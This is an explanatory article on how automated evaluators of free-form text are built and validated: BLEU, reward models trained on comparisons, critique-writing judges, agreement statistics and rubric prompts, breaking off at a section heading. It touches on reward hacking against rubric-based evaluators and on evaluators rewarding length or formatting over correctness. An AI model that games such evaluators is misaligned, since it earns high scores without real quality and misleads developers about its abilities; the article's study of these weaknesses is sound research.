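# Automated evaluators for free-form text: how they are built, checked against human ratings, and gamed

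## Tasks that only people can judge

An automated evaluator is software that scores or compares free-form text in place of a human reader. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use evaluators to measure how good a model's answers are and to train the model to give better ones. Developers need evaluators most for work that has no answer key. An essay, a piece of medical advice, a translation or a research summary can be good in many different wordings, and ordinarily a competent person has to read it to judge its quality. Competent people are slow and expensive, so developers build substitutes. Some train a reward model on human ratings to output its own scores. Others use an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model given written marking instructions, often with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that an answer either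 meets or fails.

Only testing can show how closely an automated evaluator agrees with the human raters it replaces, and that agreement can change once a model is trained to produce text the evaluator scores highly.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" come from a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who placed research tasks on a spectrum between the two. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the same terms. It defines a crisp task as one with clear evaluation criteria, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so a good result is harder to specify and reasonable experts may disagree about whether a given result is good.

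A proof-checking program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, and unit tests can check a computer program by automatically comparing its output with the expected output. Much less of a research paper summary can be checked this way. A program can check the word limit or whether a quoted figure matches the original, but it takes judgment to decide whether the summary picked the finding that matters, gave the caveats their proper weight and suits its intended reader. Two specialists can give the same summary different marks without either of them making a mistake.

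People can still agree on fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues count recognising objects in images as fuzzy because nobody can write down a full criterion for "contains a bus", yet people easily agree on which images contain one. They put ordinary writing in the same easy-to-supervise group, because people can give a reliable training signal on it, and they separate this group from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Tasks therefore differ both in whether anyone can write down the criterion and in whether human verdicts can be trusted. An evaluator that learns from human verdicts can work without a written criterion, but only if the verdicts are reliable.

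A single task can also combine parts that are easy to check with parts that require judgment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system probes another for bad behaviour. Whoever does it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the target did and how to present the results, even though the task looks crisp. Similarly, a program may pass all its unit tests and still be one that no colleague wants to maintain.

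### What reinforcement learning needs from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which an evaluator combines its verdicts on a rubric's criteria into one number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), uses that number as the reward.

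GRPO works on groups. For each prompt, the model in training (the policy) samples several answers, for instance eight. The evaluator scores every one. The algorithm then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The changed policy then answers the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

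This loop needs a score for every sampled answer, so the price of each score matters. It also needs the scores quickly, because the answers come from the policy as it stands at each step and nobody can rate them in advance. If a panel of human raters took a day to rate each step's batch, a run of 300 steps would last about ten months.

Waiting for real-world results doesn't solve this. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, points out that one can sometimes measure a fuzzy task by its later effects, such as judging a document about company culture by the firm's profits or a research idea by the benchmark gains it eventually produces. He concedes that such rewards may be sparse. They would also be hard to use in a group of eight, since a firm adopts one culture document and never learns how the other seven would have affected its profits.

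The last requirement is resolution, the ability to tell similar answers apart. Suppose seven answers score 0.70 and one scores 0.72. The mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation about 0.0066, so the top answer gets an $A$ of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Seven scores of 0 and one of 1 would give exactly the same values, because GRPO discards the general level of the scores and keeps their relative spacing. If the gap of 0.02 reflects a real difference in quality, the update favors the better answer. If the gap is noise in the evaluator, the policy moves just as far in an arbitrary direction. If the evaluator gives all eight answers 0.70, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

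Some recent methods try to get more out of these small differences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one, POW3R, which shifts weight towards the criteria on which the answers in a group get different verdicts, since a criterion that all eight answers meet can't help rank them.

Crisp tasks easily meet most of these demands. A test suite runs in seconds, costs almost nothing, and can be run on every sample. If all eight programs pass, they get equal scores, but the developer can write harder tests to separate them, which isn't possible for a research summary because it has no test suite.

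### The price of human ratings

Why not simply pay people? Take a run with 12,519 prompts that goes through the whole set five times (five epochs) and samples eight answers to each prompt on each pass. That makes

$$12{,}519 \times 5 \times 8 = 500{,}760$$

answers, each of which needs a rating. For the price of one expert rating, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, offer a real figure: they paid clinicians in Rwanda 9.17 dollars for each question–answer pair. At that rate the run costs about 4.6 million dollars in ratings alone.

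This bill is hypothetical. It assumes eight answers per prompt, and the total is proportional to that number. But the size of the run is realistic. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) lists reinforcement-learning runs of 300 steps with 64 or 512 prompts per batch, which comes to 19,200 or 153,600 prompt visits. The run here falls between the two, with 62,595 visits, counting repeats.

The price per rating is less certain. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same clinicians' ratings, gives 9.17 dollars as the fee for one response. If that fee actually covered all six answers the clinicians read for each question, the total would drop to about 765,000 dollars. But the estimate assumes only one rater per answer, and a second would double it. Doctors in richer countries also charge more, and at 100 dollars an hour, 9.17 dollars buys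 five and a half minutes. A developer who tries several training settings pays the full amount for each one.

Even much smaller jobs strain a budget. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, calls purely human evaluation of tens of thousands of items prohibitive in time and cost, and the illustrative run needs roughly half a million. Rutunda and colleagues estimated the cost of checking a system after its release. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, quality control would cost over 13 million dollars a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' fee.

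The most expensive LLM judge that Williams and colleagues tried cost about 12 cents per English-language evaluation, which would reduce the cost of the illustrative run to around 59,000 dollars. Another option is to have experts write the criteria and a machine do the marking. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that clinicians needed 17.7 minutes on average to produce an accepted rubric for one case, or 29.50 dollars at 100 dollars an hour. One such rubric for each of the 12,519 prompts would cost about 369,000 dollars, but the developer pays for each rubric only once and can use it to mark all forty answers that the policy gives to that prompt over the run. Neither estimate accounts for errors in the machine's marking.

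### Why counting shared words fails

A much older substitute costs almost nothing. A person writes one good answer, called the reference text, and a program counts how many words a candidate text shares with it. Researchers at IBM devised the best-known measure of this kind, BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), in 2001 for machine translation. ROUGE followed a few years later for summaries.

BLEU looks at runs of words, called n-grams: single words, pairs, triples and runs of four. For each length $n$ it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word counts only as often as the reference contains it; otherwise a candidate consisting of "the" seven times over would get full marks against any reference with a "the" in it. The standard version then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a penalty $B$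 for candidates that are shorter than the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. ROUGE, in its basic form, instead measures the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate.

Now let the reference be "Patients should take this drug with food", and compare two candidates.

| Candidate | Its words found in the reference | BLEU | Reference words it contains (ROUGE, single words) |
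|---|---|---|---|
| "Patients should not take this drug with food" | 7 of 8 | 0.59 | 7 of 7 |
| "Eat something when you swallow the tablet" | 0 of 7 | 0 | 0 of 7 |

The first candidate reverses the medical advice but scores 0.59 on BLEU and gets a perfect score on ROUGE. The second is a fair paraphrase and scores zero. The first candidate's four BLEU precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5. Their product is 0.125, whose fourth root is 0.59. The score is high because the inserted "not" breaks only a few of the longer word sequences that match the reference.

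BLEU was designed for use with several reference translations per sentence and for averages over a whole collection of sentences, where chance differences in wording partly cancel out. Used that way, it has often correlated well with human judgements. But a training algorithm that compares eight answers to one prompt has no collection to average over. Translation systems have also become fluent enough that a low score may only mean that a good translation uses different words from the references. BLEU is even less suited to essays and advice, because two excellent answers may differ in content as well as wording.

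### What benchmarks leave out

The difficulty of grading affects what people believe about AI systems as well as how they train them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring ability, and its makers usually want to run it on every new model, so they favour tasks that can be checked automatically. Many fuzzy tasks are left out because they are hard to grade.

The omission matters if models do worse on the missing tasks, which is plausible. Models tend to be strong on tasks where they can check their own progress, because they can try something, look at the result and try again. These tasks also make good training environments, so models get the most practice on them. Long projects in real software work probably contain a larger share of tasks with unclear goals or results that are hard to check. If so, a benchmark that leaves those tasks out will overstate what a model can do on long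 projects. People make this complaint about HCAST, a suite of software tasks that researchers use to estimate how long a job AI agents can complete.

Suppose half of real work is crisp and half is fuzzy, and a model succeeds on 80% of the crisp tasks and 40% of the fuzzy ones. Its success rate on real work is 60%, but it would score 76% on a benchmark with nine crisp tasks for every fuzzy one.

The weak point of the argument is the 40%. The direct evidence that models do worse on fuzzy work is mostly anecdotal (they seem to do worse when people grade by hand). It is thin because hardly anyone grades such tasks at scale, which is itself part of the argument. One can also hope that long tasks include some fuzzy work. An agent with an ambitious but clearly defined research goal still has to set priorities and manage its resources, and the final check partly reflects how well it does so.

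A rule of thumb for benchmark makers is that all the grading over a task's life should take no more effort than having a human do the task once. If one grading takes 5% of that effort, the rule allows about twenty gradings per task. That is enough to compare a handful of models, but the illustrative training run needs forty gradings per prompt.

### How to compare an evaluator with people

Both benchmark makers and model developers want automated evaluators, and anyone who builds one has to check it against human ratings. The result depends a good deal on what the raters do and which statistic the researchers report.

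Raters can give each text a score, say from 1 to 5, or they can compare two texts and say which is better. The data workers in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* found comparing answers quicker and easier than scoring them one at a time. Raters who compare texts also don't have to decide what a 4 means. But comparisons lose information, since the better of two texts can still be bad. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. Eight answers form 28 pairs, although one can rank the answers without judging every pair.

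For scores, a common statistic is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with the scores' ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs of texts that both raters put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. None of the three measures whether the scores are equal. If a clinician gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, all three correlations are 1, even though the two never give the same answer the same score.

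A judge that is uniformly one point too harsh does no damage in GRPO training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The same judge would wrongly reject some answers under a rule such as "release only answers that score 4 or more". *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how to respond to health misinformation, provides a real example. Its LLM judge and the averaged ratings of three PhD students in health informatics had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 and a Pearson correlation of 0.57, so the two ranked responses similarly but their exact scores differed somewhat. The study concludes that the judge is a reliable proxy for human evaluation at scale. The figures seem to support that for ranking a varied set of responses, but less clearly for uses that depend on the score itself.

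Correlation can also overstate a judge's ability. A set that mixes excellent and terrible answers is easy to put in rough order, so a judge can get a high correlation on it and still do no better than chance at ordering eight similar answers to a single prompt, which is the ability that matters for training.

For verdicts such as "good" and "bad", or "A is better" and "B is better", the simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its defect is that some agreement comes by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the raw agreement and $p_e$ the agreement one would expect if each rater handed out verdicts at random in his or her usual proportions. Then

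$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a human and a judge agree on 80% of items, and each calls half of the items good. They would both say "good" by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of items and both "bad" on another 25%, so the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Suppose next that they agree on 86% of items, which sounds better, but that each of them calls 90% of items good. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.22. Out of 100 items, the verdicts look like this:

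| | Judge: good | Judge: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Human: good | 83 | 7 |
| Human: bad | 7 | 3 |

The human found ten bad answers, and the judge caught three of them. A judge that rated every answer good without reading any would have even higher raw agreement, 90%, but its kappa would be 0.

On scales with several steps, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Williams and colleagues use quadratic weights, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two ratings.

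One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of items as well as the judge's skill. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 80% of the answers a human calls good and 80% of those the human calls bad. If the human's labels split evenly, kappa is 0.60. If the human calls 90% of the answers good, kappa for the same judge falls to about 0.35. A low kappa on a lopsided set may therefore reflect a poor judge or only the scarcity of bad answers, and the full table of verdicts is needed to tell which.

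## Evaluators trained on human ratings

Developers can use human ratings to train an evaluator as well as to test it. They adjust a neural network until its judgments come close to those of people who scored or compared the same texts. Some networks learn to predict the score a rater would give. Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons and output a number for each answer. A newer kind, the generative reward model, writes a critique before it gives a verdict.

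### Predicting a translation's score

Machine translation was a natural place to start because WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has published years of human ratings of competing systems. In 2020, Google researchers used such ratings to train BLEURT, which predicted a rating from a candidate translation and a reference text. COMET, which the translation company Unbabel released the same year, also took the original sentence as input. Both started from language models that already encoded much about word meaning, so they could give credit to a paraphrase that BLEU would score zero.

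Google's MetricX-25 is a recent descendant. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*) built it from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weights language model. Gemma is a decoder, which processes text from left to right and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). They converted it into an encoder, which processes the whole text together and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. MetricX-25 averages these vectors, and a small final layer called a regression head turns the average into a single score.

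The input consists of the source text, the candidate translation, the names of the two languages and, where one exists, a reference text. Training then reduces the distance between the predicted score $\hat{s}_i$ and the human score $s_i$. The usual loss for regression is the mean squared error over the $N$ training examples:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2$$

If the human score is 5 and the model predicts 7, that example adds 4 to the sum.

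A score of 5 means different things under different rating methods. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and give the error a category and a severity. WMT defines a minor error as one that doesn't affect meaning or usability, and a major error as one that does but leaves the text usable. A minor error generally adds 1 to the score and a major error adds 5, so a perfect translation gets 0. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark errors and their severity but not their category, and also give the whole translation a score from 0 to 100. For its 2025 error-detection task, WMT used ESA on thirteen language pairs and MQM on two.

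MetricX-25 predicts both MQM and ESA scores, but its training data included no ESA ratings. WMT introduced ESA in 2024, and one year of ratings was too little to spare for training, so Juraska and colleagues kept them for validation and trained on direct assessment scores in their place. In direct assessment, an older method, mostly non-expert raters give a score from 0 to 100 without marking errors. These scores exist for nearly fifty language pairs and are distributed similarly to ESA scores. The researchers tagged them "ESA" in the input, and at prediction time the tag determines which kind of score the network produces. Both kinds of training score were on the MQM scale, so the researchers converted the ESA predictions back to the 0–100 scale.

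Training had two stages. The first used only direct-assessment scores, rescaled to even out differences between raters. The second mixed them with an equal share of MQM scores. On English–German translations from 2024, a model trained only on direct assessment agreed with MQM raters on the ordering of 50.4% of translation pairs, counting ties as a possible verdict. A model trained only on MQM reached 54.7%, and the two-stage model reached 55.7%. When compared with ESA ratings instead, the three models were within a point of one another. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so a gap of half a point may be chance, but the English–German advantage of training on the kind of label being predicted is harder to attribute to chance.

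A version that did not use reference texts scored 55.0% on the same English–German test, less than a point below the version that used them. This matters outside translation because most prompts given to a chatbot have no reference text.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

Most developers of reward models ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, because there is no agreed way to count the errors in a piece of writing such as a short story. Comparing answers also spares raters from deciding what a number means. *UniCreative* (2026), a study of training models for creative writing, argues that it removes some of the variation that comes from the prompt's difficulty as well.

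The resulting model still scores one answer at a time, taking a prompt and an answer as input and returning a single number $r$. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, built theirs from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open-weights chat model, by adding a layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a number. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the network, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out, so it requires much less computation than generating an answer.

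To learn scores from comparisons, the developer needs a formula that connects the two. The standard choice is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any score gap into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

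$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

| Score gap $r_A - r_B$ | Probability that a rater prefers A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Confident mistakes produce the largest losses and the largest corrections, because the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores equals the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater rejected. If 73% of raters prefer A and the rest prefer B, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher than B, so in principle the gap can reflect how divided raters are.

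Now add a constant $c$ to the score of every answer to one prompt:

$$\sigma\big((r_A + c) - (r_B + c)\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose the model scores two answers about tax law 3 and 1, and two poems −4 and −6. In each pair, it predicts an 88% preference for the first. It would fit the training data equally well if both poems scored ten points higher, so the scores don't show that the weaker tax answer is better than the stronger poem. The constants aren't quite random, because one network scores all prompts, but nothing in the loss corrects them.

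Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does no harm in GRPO training, because subtracting the group's mean removes it. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, is also unaffected. A developer can compare two chatbots by their average reward if both answered the same prompts. However, a fixed pass mark would be unreliable.

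The Bradley-Terry model also cannot represent circular preferences. Raters might prefer A to B for its wit, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, but no set of three scores can reproduce all three preferences. The plain loss also treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Wang, Zeng and colleagues therefore used a scaled version, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better".

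### Reward models that write critiques

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It takes the prompt and the candidate answers, writes a critique, and then outputs scores or picks the better answer. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that agree with the human label.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, an evaluator built on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The evaluator writes principles that suit the prompt, then criticises each answer against them and gives it a score from 1 to 10. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled several of these outputs for each training example. They discarded outputs that disagreed with the label, and whole examples on which every output was right, because those were too easy. They then applied GRPO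 with a reward of +1 if the highest score went to the answer with the best label and −1 otherwise. The principles seem to matter, since average accuracy over the test benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without them.

Sampling makes each critique a little different, so one can draw 32 of them and add up their scores. A single score takes one of ten values, so ties are common, while the sum runs from 32 to 320 and gives a training algorithm more of the fine distinctions it needs. Repeated sampling can't help an ordinary reward model, which outputs the same number every time. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model to pick out the sounder half of the critiques. Adding up all the scores raised accuracy to 71.0%, and adding up only those from the selected critiques raised it to 72.8%.

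In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator without human labels. J1 compares two answers and names the better one. For 17,000 of its 22,000 training pairs, the researchers had a language model distort a real user request and answer the distorted version. That answer served as the worse answer to the original request. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, with a wrong solution as the worse answer. J1 received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, and its written reasoning settled at about 500 tokens per comparison.

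### What the reasoning adds and what it costs

Both projects tested their models on the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. Its human preference part contains votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and its correctness part uses questions with checkable answers. The figures below are the percentages of response pairs in which the evaluator picked the right response, so guessing would give about 50.

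| Evaluator | Written reasoning | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model, 27B | none | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | one critique | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | best 16 of 32 critiques | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.3 before J1 training, 70B | prompted | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| J1, 70B | about 500 tokens | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | long | 68.0 | 76.5 |

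J1's training added 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human preference. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, scores far above the 27-billion-parameter reward model on correctness and slightly below it on preference. Written reasoning seems to help on tasks that require working something out, such as a calculation, and to help much less in predicting what people will like. J1's synthetic pairs may explain part of its result, since an answer to the wrong question has a definite fault, unlike a dull story. If Arena users often disagree with each other, no evaluator could score far above these preference figures.

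The fairest comparison in the table is between the Bradley-Terry model and DeepSeek-GRM, because Liu and colleagues trained both from the same base model on all compatible data. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher on both parts, but DeepSeek-GRM scored higher on two other benchmarks, enough to finish slightly ahead overall, 69.9% to 68.6%.

Other comparisons also find modest gains from generative models. The best one trained by Wang, Zeng and colleagues scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, where a wrong answer can differ from the right one by a single word, while their best Bradley-Terry model scored 82.4%. On JudgeBench, another test of correctness, the two models scored 75.1% and 73.7%. Even this gain isn't purely the effect of writing a critique, because training a generative model from Llama 3.3 failed and they switched to a base model that already reasoned at length. Small models may gain nothing.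 *Think Twice* (2025) reports an average of 64.3% for a reasoning judge with 7 billion parameters, below even the weaker scalar models (those that output only a number). Scalar models have also kept improving. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists one with 8 billion parameters at 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench, about level with the much larger Bradley-Terry models of a year earlier.

The extra computation that generative models need is easier to establish. Wang, Zeng and colleagues estimated that a generative verdict takes more than 100 times the compute of a scalar score, before any voting, and considered this impractical for reinforcement learning. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), collects figures that vary widely. In one study, a generative model took 92.5 seconds per thousand samples and a scalar model took 18.7, about a fivefold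 difference. In another, the generative model produced about 900 tokens and the model it was compared with produced one.

Comparing every pair of answers multiplies the computation required. The illustrative training run from earlier produces 62,595 groups of eight answers. Judging all 28 pairs in each group would take about 1.75 million comparisons, or nearly 900 million tokens at J1's length. A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons. Reasoning selectively also reduces computation. The survey suggests having a scalar model score everything and pass only uncertain or important cases to a generative one. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses a single model in a similar way, running five short decodings in parallel and using their agreement to decide whether to reason at length.

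### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts also strengthens some worthless critiques, because a comparison has only two outcomes and a worthless critique leads to the right one about half the time. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics mostly avoids this problem, since few wrong derivations end in the right number.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the correct verdict for reasons that differ from a human rater's. In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution, but it cited the answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. The human rater had rejected the other answer for historical errors. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the main arguments of each critique with those of a human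 critique of the same pair. Among correct verdicts, 26% of Gemini's own critiques failed this check, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers validated the check on only 49 examples, where it was right 92% of the time. It also counts a critique as flawed if it makes a sound point that the human didn't make.

Their remedy adds a bonus when a correct verdict comes with a critique that resembles the human one. Wrong verdicts get nothing, whatever the critique. Since few datasets include human critiques, a second model learns to predict the bonus for those that don't. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 64.8%.

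Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used the critiques in more detail. They had 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. From the critiques, an auxiliary model learned to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another checked each key point in the evaluator's critique, and a formula combined the $m$ points covered correctly, the $u$ missing and the $e$ misstated:

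$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers four points, misses one and gets one wrong has $q = 8/11$, or 0.73. Again, only correct verdicts earned the bonus. Adding the bonus to the reward for verdicts raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 69.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter one. Removing it from the larger model's training raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%.

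The gain extends to at least one clearly subjective task, judging creative writing. On the LitBench benchmark, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 67.0% before any training, 66.7% after training on verdicts alone and 69.6% with the full method. But these results are new, and no independent group has repeated them. The previous method did not hold up well when Li and colleagues tested it as a baseline. It beat verdict-only training by 0.3 points on the smaller model and trailed it by 0.2 on the larger.

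### Where the labels come from

HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset from Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, is an unusually well documented example. It contains 40,476 pairs of answers that 17 language models wrote to real user prompts. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, code to people with software experience, and prompts in other languages to fluent speakers. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from "response 1 is much better" (−3) to "response 2 is much better" (+3), with no option for a tie, and justified their rating in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use language models.

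The team then filtered the ratings in a way that matters for fuzzy tasks. For each pair, it kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five people give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The last three average 1.67, so the label becomes 2, "response 2 is better", and the team discards the two ratings that clearly favored response 1. If the three closest ratings were more than two steps apart, the team dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. It kept pairs that averaged out to a tie in the dataset but did not use them to train reward models.

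The remaining ratings agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, partly because the filter removed disagreement. This makes the labels cleaner, but a reward model trained on them seldom learns which answers people disagree about, even though the Bradley-Terry formula could represent that disagreement.

Many datasets use models as raters to save money. UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, took their labels from GPT-4, so GPT-4's mistakes and its bias toward its own style passed into any reward model trained on them. Skywork-Preference, with roughly 80,000 pairs, combines human-labelled and model-labelled sources. More pairs don't necessarily make a better evaluator. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different datasets, it scored 73.6% on RM-Bench with Skywork-Preference and 77.3% with 9,125 human-labelled pairs from NVIDIA's previous dataset.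 However, NVIDIA was testing its own data, and the benchmark measures correctness rather than taste.

### Texts unlike the training data

Training fits an evaluator's scores to human ratings only on the texts in its dataset. On other texts, the scores depend on whichever features happened to separate good answers from bad ones in that dataset, and those features may no longer do so.

The code portion of HelpSteer3-Preference shows how this happens. Its raters were told to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the program worked, and a reward model trained on that portion alone learned their preferences. It got 94.0% on RM-Bench pairs in which the correct answer was also longer or better formatted, but 52.2% when the wrong answer had that advantage. On JudgeBench's coding problems, where only correctness counts, it got 54.8%. Both of the lower scores are close to the 50% expected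 from guessing.

A reward model can score high on a benchmark and still predict human preferences poorly. Liu and colleagues list a Skywork reward model at 94.1% on RewardBench, long the most popular test of reward models, but at 56.6% on the Chatbot Arena preferences. A model can learn RewardBench's quirks from similar training data. For instance, only the right answers in its mathematics section appear in a formatted box.

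Raters' habits change as well. Juraska and colleagues trained a companion model, GemSpanEval, on MQM annotations from 2020 to 2023 to mark errors in translations. On Japanese–Chinese annotations from 2024, it scored 25.3 on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the raters' marks. The same Gemma model without this training scored 28.4. The researchers suspect that the task is hard and that raters mark errors differently across years and languages.

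Developers can add examples that are missing from the training data. MetricX-25's training set includes artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because real systems produced too few for the evaluator to learn from. This only works for failures that someone has thought of. HelpSteer3-Preference's answers come from models popular in August 2024, and a newer model may write in ways that none of them did.

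The mismatch grows during reinforcement learning because the policy's texts keep changing while the evaluator stays fixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues observed this in the model that predicted their critique bonus. A frozen copy started out about as accurate as one they kept updating, then steadily lost accuracy as the critiques it scored became less like those it had learned from. The updated copy stayed accurate, but every update needed new comparisons with human critiques.

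## Evaluators that follow written instructions and rubrics

Updating a reward model takes new human judgments, but a developer can change what an LLM judge looks for by rewriting its prompt. The underlying model can already distinguish good essays or sound medical advice from bad to some extent, and the prompt specifies which qualities to assess and how to report them. Human judgment still enters through the instructions, so the verdicts depend on how well those instructions capture quality and how reliably the model applies them.

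### Inside one call to a judge

A call consists of one prompt and one reply. The prompt only has to contain the task, the text or pair of texts to judge, and the form of the verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested one prompt close to this minimum. It contains an instruction to rate how positive a sentence is from 1 to 7, explanations of what 1, 4 and 7 mean, and a request for the score in JSON, a format that a program can read. Their longest prompt, for checking answers to exam questions, adds marking principles, a five-step procedure and 14 worked examples.

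Prompts for judging free-form writing usually need more than a scale. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, had a judge mark texts that language models had written from an outline. Their prompt has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | Chief judge with experience of editing many genres |
| Criteria | Coverage of the outline, fit with the genre, logical flow, creativity |
| Scale | 1 to 10, with a description for each band of scores |
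| Reference text | Usually a professional's original, which marks the level of a 6 |
| Reply | A score, then comments on the outline, the style and the comparison with the reference, then a verdict |

A language model writes its reply in order, so a score given first can't draw on the analysis that follows. With an ordinary model, a developer who wants the analysis to influence the score has to ask for the analysis first. Reasoning models avoid this problem by working through the text before they begin the visible reply.

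### One text, two texts or a reference

A judge that scores texts one at a time needs one call per text, and its scores can go straight into a training algorithm. But what a score of 7 means depends on the prompt and the judge's own training, and several decent answers will often get the same score. A judge that compares two texts doesn't need a standard for each score. It only has to detect, for example, that one summary gives the sample size and the other doesn't. But ranking a group of answers this way can take many more calls, and the verdict on two texts can change when their order is switched.

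A judge's prompt can include a reference text as the standard. If an exam question has one right answer, the judge only has to check whether the candidate's answer matches the reference, which is a fairly well-defined task. Matching is the wrong test for an essay, because a good essay can argue something the reference doesn't. Feng and colleagues therefore gave a 6 to any text as good as the reference and up to 10 to a better one. Each candidate gets its own score, as in single-text scoring, but the judge compares every candidate with the same text.

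### Scores between the whole numbers

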